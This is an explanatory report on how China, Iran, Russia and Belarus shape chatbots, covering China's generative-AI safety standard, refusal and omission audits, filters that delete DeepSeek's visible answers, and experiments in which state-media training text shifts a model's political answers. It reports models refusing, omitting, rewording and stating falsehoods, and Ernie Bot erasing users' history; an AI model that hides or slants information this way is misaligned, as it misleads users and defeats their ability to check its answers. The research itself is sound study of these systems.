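Engineers need specific criteria to test whether a model upholds the core socialist values. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, supplied them and set out how companies should assess a chatbot before filing it. The State Administration for Market Regulation issued a national standard, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), in April 2025, and it took effect that November. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and a research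 institute of the Ministry of Public Security helped to draft both documents, and DeepSeek helped to draft the second.

Both documents list the same 31 risks. Eight are violations of core socialist values, described in nearly the same words as in Article 4. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial offences, and seven are violations of other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two, inaccuracy and unreliability, concern services such as medical advice, where a bad answer can do serious harm. Both documents also give the same figures for the checks.

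| What the company checks | Smallest sample | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of text, before and after collection | None given | At most 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content |
| Whole corpus, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% free of such content |
| Whole corpus, by software | 10% of the corpus | At least 98% free of such content |
| Model's answers to risky questions | 1,000 questions | At least 90% free of all 31 risks |
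| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should not refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

### Checking one source of text

Suppose a company wants to add a labour news site's archive of 40,000 articles to its corpus. The standard treats a website's domain name as one source. Before collecting the archive, the company has to check a random sample, using human reviewers, a keyword search or a classifier. It samples 500 articles, and its reviewers flag 31, mostly strike reports that they think undermine social stability.

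31 ÷ 500 = 6.2 percent

This is over the limit, so the company is not allowed to collect the archive. If the sample is representative, it loses about 37,500 harmless articles along with the roughly 2,500 that its reviewers would have flagged.

If 20 articles were flagged, the share would be 4 percent and the archive would pass. The company would then collect it, check a second sample against the same limit, and filter out individual articles before training. Most of the strike reports would be left out in either case, but if the archive passed, the model would still learn from the rest of it.

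The company has some influence over the result because it chooses the sample size. If 6.2 percent of the archive is objectionable, it would still pass a single check of only 100 articles about four times in ten. The result also depends heavily on how reviewers interpret "social stability", and a reviewer who is unsure has little reason to risk approving an article. A site about strikes is much more likely to fail than a state news agency. The rule can therefore skew a corpus towards official accounts even if nobody draws up a list of forbidden sites.

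### Questions to refuse and questions to answer

Companies should also keep a list of at least 10,000 keywords to help screen training text and users' questions. They should update it at least once a week, which lets them add terms for scandals that people are still discussing. The list needs 200 keywords for each risk listed under core socialist values and 100 for each kind of discrimination.

8 × 200 + 9 × 100 = 2,500

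The company chooses the other 7,500 itself.

To test the model, the company writes at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks and updates them monthly. It puts at least 1,000 of these questions to the model, and no more than one in ten answers may fail. The test applies to the model's own output, before any other program has processed it, so the company has to train the model to give acceptable answers and cannot rely on a filter to remove bad ones.

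A model that refused everything would pass this test, so the company needs two more sets of at least 500 questions each. One has questions the model should refuse, with at least 20 for each of the 17 risks that concern core socialist values or discrimination. The other has questions it should answer, on subjects that include China's political system, history, image, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs". The model may refuse no more than 15 questions in a sample of 300 from this second set.

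Together, these tests favour answers that repeat the official account or leave out the awkward part. Those are the safest answers if a model may neither refuse a question about Chinese history nor harm the nation's image. A Chinese company would have to decide which set a question like our student's belonged in. "Who fired first?" could be an ordinary question about history or an attempt to draw out harmful content.

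### How binding the figures are

The State Administration for Market Regulation issued the 2025 document as a recommended standard. Its main text presents the 5 percent limit on sources and the 90 percent pass rate for answers as requirements, but the keyword list, the sets of questions, the refusal rates and the limits for the whole corpus are now in an appendix marked "for reference". Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which published English translations of both documents, thinks it is unclear whether China can enforce the stricter parts, given how fiercely its AI companies compete.

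Still, the standard supports registration, so a company that wants to launch a chatbot has a strong reason to meet the figures. It can do the assessment itself or hire someone else to do it. TC260 required at least three responsible people, including the company's legal representative, to sign an in-house assessment, which gives managers a personal reason to be cautious.

The 2025 standard omits three of TC260's clauses from 2024. The first banned training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity rules. The second required companies that build on someone else's foundation model to use a registered one. The third called for measures such as suspension against users who entered illegal or unhealthy information three times in a row or five times in a day. Companies now set that threshold themselves and announce it to users. Without the ban on blocked information, developers could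 have more foreign text to work with, although they must still check it against the same 5 percent limit and combine it "reasonably" with domestic text.

### Changes in 2026

An amended Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026, with higher penalties for a range of violations, according to NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China*. The law's new article on AI, which the law firm Haynes Boone quotes, provides for both closer safety supervision and support for the technology. Chatbot companies may now face larger penalties, because the 2023 measures rely on this law for theirs.

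Enforcement also increased during the year, which China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026) attributes to rules on labelling AI-generated content and new rules for particular sectors. By September the CAC had removed more than 5.61 million pieces of content in a campaign against the misuse of AI, according to People's Daily's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026). The regulator said the companies behind four leading chatbots, Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and Ernie Bot, had tightened their review of training text and output. The announced targets were false information, violent or vulgar content, impersonation and harm to children. The penalties that the CAC publicised concerned impersonation and sexual or other content harmful to minors, so they are little guide to how it treats political answers.

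China's first rules for AI companions, chatbots that simulate a personality and offer "sustained emotional interaction", came into force in July 2026. Providers must remind users to reflect on their use after two continuous hours and intervene when someone shows signs of dependency, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). The rules do not cover chatbots for work, education or research, so they do not address a person's reliance on an ordinary chatbot for all their news.

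A draft of the companion rules also went further than the 2025 standard by specifying what kind of training text companies must include, whereas the standard mainly covers what they must remove. The draft required companies to use data that conforms to core socialist values and traditional Chinese culture, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* doubted that companies could easily turn such a requirement into a working procedure.

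### What the models refuse, leave out and get wrong

A model can withhold information by refusing to answer, leaving out the important part of an answer, or stating something false. Users will notice a refusal, but they may need to know the subject already to spot an omission or a false statement.

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) is the most detailed comparison. Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models. The four Chinese models were BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Baidu's Ernie Bot, all from 2023, and DeepSeek, from 2025. The other five were versions of Meta's Llama 2 and OpenAI's GPT. The questions came from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. Pan and Xu asked most models each question in 100 separate conversations, so their results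 are much more reliable than a single answer about Suharto.

In Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek about 36 percent, Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. None of the American models refused more than 2.8 percent. Nine models is a small number, but one can judge whether such a gap could be chance by counting the ways to assign the "Chinese" labels. There are 126 ways to pick four models out of nine, and only one picks the four that refused most. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* applied this method to a different set of models.

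1 ÷ 126 = 0.8 percent

This somewhat overstates the evidence, because the five American models come from only two companies and are not really independent of each other.

Omissions are harder to count. The Chinese models generally gave shorter answers, even when Pan and Xu excluded refusals, which suggests that the models left things out. When the researchers asked one Chinese model about internet censorship, it answered that the government manages the internet "in accordance with the law" and did not mention the system that blocks foreign websites. An official could defend that claim, but a reader would not learn from the answer that censorship exists.

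Pan and Xu also measured how often answers were completely inaccurate, meaning that they lacked the key facts. The rate was about 22 percent for DeepSeek, 8 percent for BaiChuan and ChatGLM, and between 6 and 10 percent for the American models. Refusals cannot have counted as inaccurate, since BaiChuan refused far more than 8 percent of the time. If the rate is a share of all responses, including refusals, about a fifth of the answers that BaiChuan did give were completely inaccurate.

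This measure combines omissions with false statements. It includes evasive answers like the one about internet censorship, and a Chinese model's claim that Liu Xiaobo was a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Liu was a Chinese dissident who won the Nobel Peace Prize while in prison. The developers probably didn't train the model to say this. Censorship may have removed so much about Liu from the Chinese web that the training data contained almost nothing about him, and language models often generate false answers in such cases.

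### Whether the rules are the cause

Pan and Xu tested other explanations for why Chinese models refused more questions than American ones. The gap was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions in the set, which suggests that lower quality or general caution do not fully explain it. The models refused somewhat less in English, but language made much less difference than country of origin, so Chinese-language text does not appear to be the main cause.

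The second comparison counts against the idea that the models merely reflect Chinese internet culture, but it can't separate the effects of filtering the corpus from those of later tuning. A company has to check English sources against the same list of risks, so careful filtering could affect a model's answers in both languages.

ChatGLM, the only Chinese model in the study that dates from before the 2023 measures took effect, refused least often. This may be because it predates the measures, but its origin in academic research could explain it just as well.

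The regulator's own reports give more direct evidence. Pan and Xu quote the CAC's account of a 2025 campaign during which BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and two other companies improved their blocking of "politically sensitive and pornographic content". So companies changed their systems under official pressure, and at least some of the changes were political. How much of the gap in refusals these changes explain is unknown, and Pan and Xu do not claim to have proved a cause.

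Pan and Xu's results are also getting old. They wrote the questions in June 2023, according to their supporting information, and three of the four Chinese models they tested come from that year. They did not test Qwen, which matters most to Thailand and Singapore.

Refusals can also have causes unrelated to Chinese law. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) tested models on political figures and found that some apparent refusals occurred because the model had no information about the person. Qwen and DeepSeek refused most often in Arabic, while Claude and GPT refused more often in Chinese. According to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), the topics DeepSeek refused most in mid-2025 included freedom of speech in China. But OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged only 2.4 percent of the material overall, also flagged Chinese subjects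 such as the one-child policy.

Models built outside China can also apply other countries' limits on speech. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, tested ten commercial models, including DeepSeek, with requests for political criticism. On average, the models refused 34 percent of requests about five countries with restrictive speech laws, including China, Thailand and Cambodia, compared with 14 percent of requests about freer countries (Fortune, 2026). The researchers were in Australia, where none of the restrictive laws apply. A Cambodian who uses a foreign chatbot to avoid official limits may therefore still encounter some of them, though refusal rates varied widely between models.

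### Suppression in the model and suppression by a filter

A chatbot may fail to answer because the model never learned the facts, or because it learned them and was then tuned not to repeat them. Both causes are in the model's weights, so any copy of the model has them too. A third possible cause is a filter outside the model, which may remove a full answer after the model has written it.

Gazzetta, a research lab that studies how information reaches people under censorship, came across such a filter in November 2025. In *DeepSeek's double life*, the lab tested DeepSeek, ChatGPT and Gemini on five situations that Chinese workers might face. These included overtime at technology companies, organising colleagues, a protest by delivery drivers, and the Jasic case of 2018, in which the authorities arrested workers trying to form an independent union.

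When the researchers asked directly how to strike, DeepSeek would begin to explain, then delete its text and apologise that it could not answer. The researchers could take screenshots before the text disappeared, so the model evidently had the information. When they asked about "collective pressure actions" instead of strikes, DeepSeek gave detailed advice. It recommended finding allies, agreeing on demands, choosing representatives whom everyone would support if managers retaliated, and preparing for failure. When they asked about overtime, it also provided addresses and phone numbers of local labour offices without being asked for them, though Gazzetta does not report checking them.

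ChatGPT and Gemini discussed strikes freely but gave less information about how Chinese workers could act. ChatGPT recommended contacting two organisations. One had closed years earlier and the other operates abroad, and Gazzetta warns that trying to reach them could attract the authorities' attention. Gemini analysed the Jasic case well but kept advising workers to consult a lawyer, whom many could not afford. The Chinese system gave the most useful local information, which supports part of the case for domestic models. However, users had to guess which words would get past its filter, and the people who most needed the information were the least likely to have time to do so.

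Gazzetta does not report refusal rates or how many times it asked each question, and it found that DeepSeek could respond differently to the same question on different occasions. The experiment is good evidence that DeepSeek held information back, since the deleted text was visible, but it does not show how often this happens. The comparison of knowledge is less certain because it rests on the researchers' own judgement of a few answers.

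Some of DeepSeek's answers in these tests probably came from training rather than a filter. When the researchers criticised China's official trade union federation, DeepSeek responded that the federation stands firmly with the working class. When they began by praising the federation and asked how it could do even better, DeepSeek conceded that some aspects could improve. However, a filter could also insert a prepared statement.

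Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, found clearer signs of suppression inside the model. For 646 politically sensitive prompts, they compared DeepSeek's answers with the reasoning it wrote out beforehand. Sensitive material often appeared in the reasoning but was missing or reworded in the answer. References to government accountability, transparency and civic mobilisation tended to drop out. A keyword filter would usually block a whole answer, so selective rewording suggests that the model learned to do this during tuning. In the harbour example, the reasoning might mention the survivors' testimony while the answer described only "a tragic incident".

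Pan and Xu's figures probably reflect the models more than the filters on public apps, because they mostly used companies' developer interfaces. In manual tests, they also saw systems shut down whole conversations. Ernie Bot would suggest a new topic and then erase the earlier exchange from the user's history, so the user could not check what had triggered the shutdown.

A researcher can separate the two kinds of suppression in an open-weights model by running it on a private computer and asking it the same questions. Any refusals that remain must come from the weights. ThaiLLM, for example, inherited Qwen's weights but not the filter on Alibaba's chatbot. Its developers can train it to stop refusing questions about Chinese politics, but they would have to supply new text to teach it facts that Qwen never learned.

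None of these audits measured what users came to believe. Pan and Xu expect the effect to depend on what users already know. People who know about a forbidden subject may ask a chatbot about it mainly to test the system, and they learn little from a refusal. People who know nothing about it might accept a short, bland answer as complete. China began blocking ChatGPT in February 2023, which makes it harder for these users to compare answers.

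### Vietnam

Vietnam is also a one-party state that wants its own AI. According to Just Security, earlier research by Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, found that the rules in both China and Vietnam require chatbots from domestic and foreign companies to follow the Communist Party's line on sensitive topics. Vietnam imprisons people for publishing criticism of the government, so local developers have reason to be careful even where the rules are vague.

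No public audit like Pan and Xu's appears to exist for Vietnamese chatbots. One would be fairly easy to do, because SEA-LION, Gemma and Qwen all handle Vietnamese and could serve as a comparison. It would help to show whether a state can get the same answers through broad laws and companies' fear of breaking them, without setting percentages as China does.

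## Iran and Russia: national AI for a closed-off internet

China blocks ChatGPT but leaves people a choice of domestic chatbots. In Iran, most people lost all access to the global internet for more than three months of 2026 and could look things up only on the domestic network. A state chatbot on such a network could become a main source of information by default, because its users would have little to check it against.

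Human rights groups and companies that measure internet traffic have documented well how Iran and Russia close off their internet. Iran has promised a national assistant, and Russia and Belarus have proposed a joint model, but there is no public evidence that either is a working service. Russia does have commercial assistants, and researchers have tested how the models behind them answer political questions.

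### A network that can run alone

Iran has spent nearly two decades building the National Information Network, a set of data centres, apps and websites that can run without a connection abroad. The government says the network improves services and saves foreign currency. ASL19's *Countering Misinformation* (2026) argues that its main purpose is political control. According to New Lines Magazine's *Iran's Internet Blackout Was Decades in the Making*, officials wanted a domestic replacement for every foreign service they blocked, such as the video site Aparat for YouTube. One company runs most of the gateways that carry internet traffic into and out of the country, so the authorities can close them while keeping banks and approved services online.

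They closed them twice in 2026. Vesteinsson (2026), in *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet*, Freedom House's annual survey, records a near-total shutdown of 20 days in January, when the authorities killed thousands of protesters. Another began on 28 February, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and lasted about 88 days. DW's *Iran turns internet back on, but old restrictions remain* (2026) dates the partial reopening to the last week of May. Between 1 January and 27 May, most Iranians were therefore cut off on almost three days out of four:

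(20 + 88) ÷ 147 = 73 percent

Other counts of the January shutdown's length are lower. New Lines Magazine gives about seven days, and Filterwatch's *A Month of Iran's Internet* (2026) gives 18. Access returned in stages, so the length depends partly on what counts as restored access.

The January shutdown would probably have silenced a domestic chatbot as well. Filterwatch, which monitors Iranian censorship, reports that even the domestic National Information Network was largely inaccessible from 8 January. Its *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran's 2026 Shutdown* (2026) says that domestic messengers and business services resumed around 17 January. The same report mentions a messaging app that kept working on domestic servers during the blackout, so the cut may not have been complete. Filterwatch's *The Digital Frontline* (2026) reports that the domestic network stayed up from the start of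 the second shutdown. That shutdown lasted 88 days, under the conditions for which Iran's planners had said their AI platform was designed.

### The platform announced in March 2025

Hossein Afshin, Iran's vice-president for science, unveiled a prototype of the national AI platform on 15 March 2025. Sharif University of Technology in Tehran was the main partner, and the project involved 16 faculty members and more than 70 researchers, according to CISTC's *Iran unveils national open-source AI platform to align with global advancements*, an official account. The platform is closer to a toolkit for companies than to a chatbot, with language models, models that interpret images, speech recognition, and software for training and running other models.

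Iran International's *Iran unveils national AI platform prototype* quotes Hamidreza Rabiei, who heads one of the institutes involved: "if the internet is cut off, nothing will happen to the platform". This is technically plausible. When someone in Tehran uses ChatGPT, their question goes to a server abroad, so cutting the international link cuts off their access. If the model's parameters are on a server in Tehran, the question only has to cross the domestic network. Any open-weights model downloaded beforehand would work the same way.

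Neither account names a base model. Rabiei said the platform uses no foreign APIs, which means it does not send requests to a foreign company's model. CISTC describes the technology as entirely indigenous, but also reports that the platform uses open-source software. That could include a copy of Qwen or Llama, so it is unclear whether Sharif's researchers trained a language model from scratch.

A model running on a closed network also has no information about events after its training, except what it can retrieve from domestic documents. Suppose someone had asked such a model in April 2026 how many protesters the security forces killed in January. Freedom House puts the number in the thousands and notes estimates of up to 30,000. Neither figure could have been in the training data of a model trained in 2025, and most of the pages it could retrieve would have come from media that the state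 allows. Even an unaltered foreign model would tend to repeat the official account under those conditions.

A domestic system also needs intact buildings and a steady power supply. On 30 March 2026, power fluctuations at one Iranian data centre started fires in several server racks, and failures spread through the domestic network, according to Filterwatch's *Under Fire* (2026). A week later, an airstrike hit the computing centre at Sharif University of Technology. The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026) reports that the centre supports the national AI platform. The university's president wrote in an open letter that the strike destroyed servers and research data collected over decades. How much of the platform survived is unknown.

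Iranian officials also planned a public chatbot, the national AI assistant. Afshin hoped to present a "stable and practical version" by the end of the Iranian year, around 20 March 2026, and described it as the start of a national initiative rather than a finished product, according to CISTC's *Iran to launch stable version of national AI Assistant by mid-March*. The full version of the platform, open to the general public as well as researchers, was due the same month, according to CISTC's *Iran embarks on AI development with national open-source platform*. Both deadlines fell in the first weeks of the war, and there appears to be no record of either launching. In Iran Daily's *Iran to launch national GPU farm for AI training by late September*, Afshin said that the AI processors might come online slightly late and that work on the platform and the assistant was continuing.

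### What Iranians used during the shutdowns

There is no evidence that Iranians used a domestic chatbot in either shutdown, let alone relied on one. In *Under Fire*, Filterwatch lists the domestic services for which the government reported growth by March 2026, and none is a chatbot. The government reported 55.5 million users for the messenger Rubika, 40.4 million for Eitaa and 28.7 million for Bale, and 8.7 million visits that month to the search engine iran.ir. Filterwatch considers these figures inflated, and it may have missed a small chatbot inside one of the messengers. But the government would probably have publicized a successful national assistant.

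ChatGPT, an American service, is the only chatbot known to have been on the permitted network. By 28 January the authorities had put it on a short list of foreign services that people could reach, along with Google, Bing and the programming site GitHub. Instagram, Telegram, YouTube and X remained blocked. Filterwatch attributes the list partly to economic need, since the communications minister had put the cost of the blackout at 5 trillion tomans a day. The government apparently considered ChatGPT useful enough to the economy, or harmless enough politically, to restore access to it before social media.

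The second shutdown cut off most foreign services again. In May the Tehran newspaper Shargh reported that developers could not reach foreign AI tools reliably, according to Iran International's *Iran's internet curbs choke AI startup opportunities* (2026). People with money could get around some of the restrictions. ASL19 found that settings for a working virtual private network cost up to $20 per gigabyte, and it puts the average monthly salary in Iran at $200 to $300. By May, telecommunications companies were selling "Internet Pro" packages at five times the normal price to customers who agreed to surveillance.

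People who had to use domestic services still distrusted them. *Internet shutdown pushes Iranians onto distrusted domestic apps* (Heidarkhani, 2026) reports complaints about slow speeds, censorship and possible spying. A computer student in Tehran could find nothing worth learning on the domestic network. One user reported that the search engine Zarebin returned no results for "women's underwear" but many for "men's underwear". Others complained that government-linked channels had falsely reported the death of Israel's prime minister. When the domestic apps shut down accounts that reposted foreign news, new ones replaced them.

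These people had contacted Iran International, a broadcaster critical of the Iranian government, so they probably distrusted the state more than most Iranians do. Their experience may also not apply to chatbots, because a chatbot's omissions are harder to spot than an empty page of search results.

### Sanctions and the plan to disconnect

Iranians also face restrictions from abroad. Gooya News' *اختلال دسترسی ایرانی‌ها به چت‌جی‌پی‌تی* (2026), a Persian-language report from October, says that ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Claude have been closed to Iranian addresses since they launched. Although Iran's government had cut its citizens off in the spring, its communications ministry had at other times bypassed the ChatGPT restriction so that people could use the app normally. The workaround stopped working in October, and users saw a message that their country was not supported.

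Behzad Akbari, a deputy communications minister, says the United States blocks about 30 percent of the internet's main sites and services for Iranians, including cloud services and programming tools. Gooya News, which reported the figure, does not explain how he arrived at it. But anyone in Iran who opens the ChatGPT app can see the restriction, which is a good reason to want a model that foreign companies cannot withdraw.

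Sanctions also make such a model harder to build. The Boston Globe's *Iranians condemn strike on a top university* (2026) notes that Sharif is under American, European and British sanctions over alleged cooperation with military and nuclear organisations. Iran International cites a European Union report that most of Iran's imported AI hardware comes through the United Arab Emirates. Recorded Future (2026), a security company, judges that sanctions and isolation have severely limited the country's AI plans. The priorities it lists for Tehran are cyber operations, influence campaigns, intelligence, military systems and domestic repression, and do not include helping citizens find information.

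Iran's wish to withstand sanctions is hard to separate from the wish to cut people off, because a system that keeps running when foreigners cut the connection will also keep running when the government does. In February 2026 Iran approved a ten-year strategy for "passive defence", meaning protection of infrastructure without weapons. The strategy requires the ability to disconnect the domestic network from the global internet in a crisis. CISTC had earlier reported that the AI platform met "non-operational defense standards", probably a loose translation of the same term.

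### The Russian and Belarusian plan

In July 2025 Sergei Glazyev, state secretary of the Union State of Russia and Belarus, proposed an AI model built on the two countries' traditional values. He said it should be one that "can be trusted, relied upon and provide objective information" (Romanenko, 2025, *Russia and Belarus plan to create AI model based on "traditional values"*, citing Belarusian state media). Officials elsewhere usually talk about language, culture or independence, but Glazyev openly wanted people to rely on the model.

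Glazyev was worried that young people mostly used American and Chinese models. He also said that a Western model had recently displayed racism and Nazism and glorified fascism, according to Ukrainian News' *Russia and Belarus want to create "traditional" neural network*. He probably meant Grok, Elon Musk's xAI chatbot, which had praised Hitler in public posts that week. The complaint was fair, but ordinary safety tuning would address it without reference to tradition. Glazyev also spoke of preserving "fundamental and traditional values" but did not define them, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia and Belarus to Develop AI Rooted in Traditional Values* (2025).

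The joint model may never be built. In Reform.news' *Karanik Does Not Rule Out Joint AI Model With Russia*, Uladzimir Karanik, the head of Belarus's National Academy of Sciences, did not rule it out but went no further. He said that scientists in the two countries were exchanging results but not trying to compete with well-known models. They were adapting open-source language models for design, engineering and data analysis, where traditional values would seldom come up.

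Ukraine Crisis Media Center's *Sovereign Intelligence* describes a Russian law under which models would have to pass a government check against traditional values, including patriotism and historical memory, to be officially classed as "sovereign". It is unclear whether Russia has adopted it. dev.ua's *Russia wants to create a "sovereign" AI with "correct" values*, which cites a Ukrainian state agency, indicates that officials are still working on the criteria.

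Both sources are Ukrainian and have reason to stress the danger. Ukraine Crisis Media Center concludes that the law would turn AI into "an automated ideological censor". Whether it would depends on how models are tested. China's standard sets exact figures, but a vague Russian check might change models a great deal or might only certify them as they are.

President Vladimir Putin has given a broader reason for national models, warning that copying Western technology leads to "technological and ideological dependence" (UNITED24 Media, *Russia Bets on Sovereign AI to Guard Culture From Western Digital Influence*). The Moscow Times notes that Western sanctions after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine have made technological dependence a more pressing concern. Russia now offers "sovereign" AI to governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America that distrust Western models' privacy practices and content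 controls, according to Kohanets's *Russia Says Its AI Lacks the Brains—but Excels at "Traditional Values"*.

### GigaChat and Alice

Russians already have domestic assistants in GigaChat, from the state-controlled bank Sberbank, and Alice, which the internet company Yandex runs on its YandexGPT models. According to The Moscow Times, a Ghent University team compared 14 leading models and found the most political censorship in YandexGPT and GigaChat, more even than in the Chinese models. Both routinely avoided sensitive questions by declining to discuss the topic or referring the user to other sources.

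This evidence comes from real systems, unlike the plans for a joint model, but it covers only part of the problem. Some refusals may reflect missing information, and a high refusal rate does not measure how slanted the remaining answers are. Alice may also answer differently from YandexGPT, the model tested, because Yandex can add documents and filters to the finished assistant.

Someone with a normal internet connection can follow the models' advice to look elsewhere, but during a shutdown, the only other sources people can reach may be those the state has approved.

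### Russia's list of permitted services

In September 2025, Russia introduced a "register of socially significant services" that internet providers are supposed to keep available during shutdowns. Vesteinsson's examples are state media, the social networks VK and Odnoklassniki, and the state-owned messenger Max. None of these is an AI assistant, but the register includes other services, and it is unclear whether GigaChat or Alice is among them. Max and VK, which are already on the register, could also add a chatbot to their apps.

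Listing a site on the register does not guarantee access to it. When the authorities restricted mobile internet around the Victory Day holiday in May 2026, people reported that even listed sites did not open.

Russia's shutdowns have also been narrower than Iran's. Those Vesteinsson describes mainly affected mobile connections, including a 19-day shutdown in Moscow in March 2026. In parts of the Ulyanovsk region, mobile restrictions began in November 2025, and officials said they would last until the war in Ukraine ended. People with fixed lines at home presumably kept wider access, though the state blocks many foreign sites on those lines too and has been making virtual private networks harder to use. Since February 2026, the Federal Security Service has been able to order a shutdown whenever the president issues a decree.

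Before the presidential election of January 2025, the Belarusian government ordered a block on every website hosted outside the country, according to Just Security. A Union State chatbot hosted in Minsk would have stayed online during that block, when voters could not easily check its answers against foreign news.

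## Experiments on state media in training data

Chinese companies suppress answers deliberately, but Hutt argued in 2023 that a government that controls its press can influence even a foreign company's chatbot without giving anyone an order, because the chatbot's training text includes that press. Waight, Yang and colleagues tested this idea in six linked studies, mostly on Chinese text, in *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (2026). They write in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* that they have no evidence that governments were trying to influence the models.

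### How much state text is in the corpora

According to Blueprint for Free Speech's *State media control generates regime-friendly chatbot responses*, the researchers started with two sets of text that the Chinese state had demonstrably shaped: 530,694 newspaper articles that they had traced to government scripts, and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, a study app linked to the Communist Party. They then searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, a large open corpus taken from web crawls, for documents that shared five-word sequences with these articles.

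More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 percent of the total. Waight and colleagues report that the share rose as high as 24 percent among documents that mention political leaders or institutions. The second figure is more relevant to political answers, because a model learns little about political leaders from unrelated text such as recipes and product reviews. Matches outnumbered original articles by about four to one, which suggests that other sites had copied or reused much of the text.

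The matching documents outnumber pages from Chinese Wikipedia by 41 to 1. This ratio makes the imbalance look worse than it is, because CulturaX appears to contain only about 76,000 Wikipedia pages. Chinese Wikipedia has more than a million articles, and developers often add all of them to their training data separately.

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training text, so *Memorization Evidence* tested what their models had memorised. It gave each model the first half of each of 2,000 distinctive phrases, 1,000 from state media and 1,000 from the general web. A phrase counted as memorised if the model's ending was close to the real one, even if a fair number of characters differed. The models completed between 3 and 10 percent of the state media phrases, a rate at least as high as for general web text, and newer models completed more. This is good evidence that the models were trained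 on the phrases, but it does not show where the training text containing them came from or whether it changed the models' political answers.

For other languages, the best figures come from *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* by Li, Haider and colleagues (2026). They counted pages from state and public media websites in FineWeb, another open collection of web text, and labelled each outlet as independent (like the BBC) or controlled.

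| Language | Share of pages from state and public media | Controlled outlets' share of those pages |
|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% |
| Turkmen | 8.3% | 62.8% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% |
| Kazakh | 5.3% | 68.0% |
| Vietnamese | 2.0% | 97.8% |
| Lao | 1.7% | 94.3% |
| Thai | 0.2% | 95.8% |
| Chinese | 0.2% | 74.8% |

The Chinese figure is about an eighth of the 1.64 percent in CulturaX. The two corpora differ, but the figure is probably lower mainly because Li and colleagues counted only the outlets' own sites and missed copies on other sites. If Cambodian websites reprint official news, the Khmer figure is too low as well.

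However, not all of the Khmer pages come from the Cambodian state. The controlled category includes American broadcasters such as Voice of America, which the database behind the labels reclassified in 2025. Li and colleagues found about 82,000 pages from Cambodian state outlets in languages other than English, out of 1.59 million Khmer pages in the whole collection:

82,000 ÷ 1,590,000 = 5.2 percent

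Cambodian state outlets therefore supply at most 5.2 percent of the Khmer pages, and other governments' media supply at least 1.6 percent.

### What further training did to the answers

Waight and colleagues tested whether such text changes a model by giving Llama 2, a 13-billion-parameter model from Meta, additional training on Chinese documents. They trained one version on scripted news, one on other state-controlled news, and one on general Chinese web text from CulturaX. They then asked each version about China's leaders, institutions and politics, and compared its answers with those of Llama 2 without the extra training. If the training made no difference, the new version would give the more favourable answer about half the time.

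After training on 6,400 scripted documents, the new version of the model gave a more favourable answer than the original in about 80 percent of comparisons in Chinese, according to *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*. Other state news and general web text also made the answers more favourable, but state news had a smaller effect than the scripts, and web text had the smallest. So part of the change came from training on Chinese web text, which already contains a good deal of state material, and the scripts added to that effect.

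The training reversed some of the model's answers. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is "an autocratic country". After training on 64,000 scripted documents, the model answered that China is a democracy. The training also affected answers in other languages, especially those that share characters with mainland Chinese, such as Japanese.

The amount of text needed was tiny. Llama 2's original corpus had about 2 trillion tokens. If each of the 6,400 documents had 1,000 tokens, the addition was:

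(6,400 × 1,000) ÷ 2,000,000,000,000 = 0.0003 percent

A model is more sensitive to documents it was trained on recently, as Good Authority points out. Llama 2 had also been trained on little Chinese text before the experiment. The experiment therefore cannot show how much state media influences a commercial model that is also trained on trillions of other words.

The experiment is a better guide to ThaiLLM and most versions of SEA-LION, which are also foreign models with further training. But their developers used mixed text, and news and government documents made up less than 3 percent of the text used for the smaller ThaiLLM. Any official material therefore probably had a much weaker effect than in an experiment that used nothing else.

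### Why a ratio of 100 to 1 does not settle the answer

Suppose a web crawl of our hypothetical country finds 10,000 articles about the dock strike from state media and 100 from independent outlets. Two developers start from this crawl.

Developer A removes duplicates and finds that the state articles are reprints of only 500 originals. A quality filter then removes 200 of these as boilerplate, along with 10 of the independent articles. Developer A considers the independent reporting more informative, so it trains the model on each of the remaining independent articles four times.

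Developer B keeps all the copies. A filter against "unverified claims" removes half the independent articles, and the developer trains the model on each state article twice because it regards official sources as reliable.

| Stage | Developer A: state / independent | Developer B: state / independent |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl | 10,000 / 100 | 10,000 / 100 |
| After removing copies | 500 / 100 | 10,000 / 100 (copies kept) |
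| After filtering | 300 / 90 | 10,000 / 50 |
| After weighting | 300 / 360 | 20,000 / 50 |
| State articles seen per independent one | 0.8 | 400 |

Two developers built corpora from the same crawl. Independent reporting makes up most of one corpus, but almost none of it remains in the other, even though neither developer had to take a position on who fired first.

All three steps occur in practice. FineWeb was deduplicated within each crawl but not between crawls, because models trained on the fully deduplicated text performed worse. As a result, its English part contains 79 million state and public media articles, of which only 21 million are distinct. In the other languages, 37 million of the 39 million such articles are distinct.

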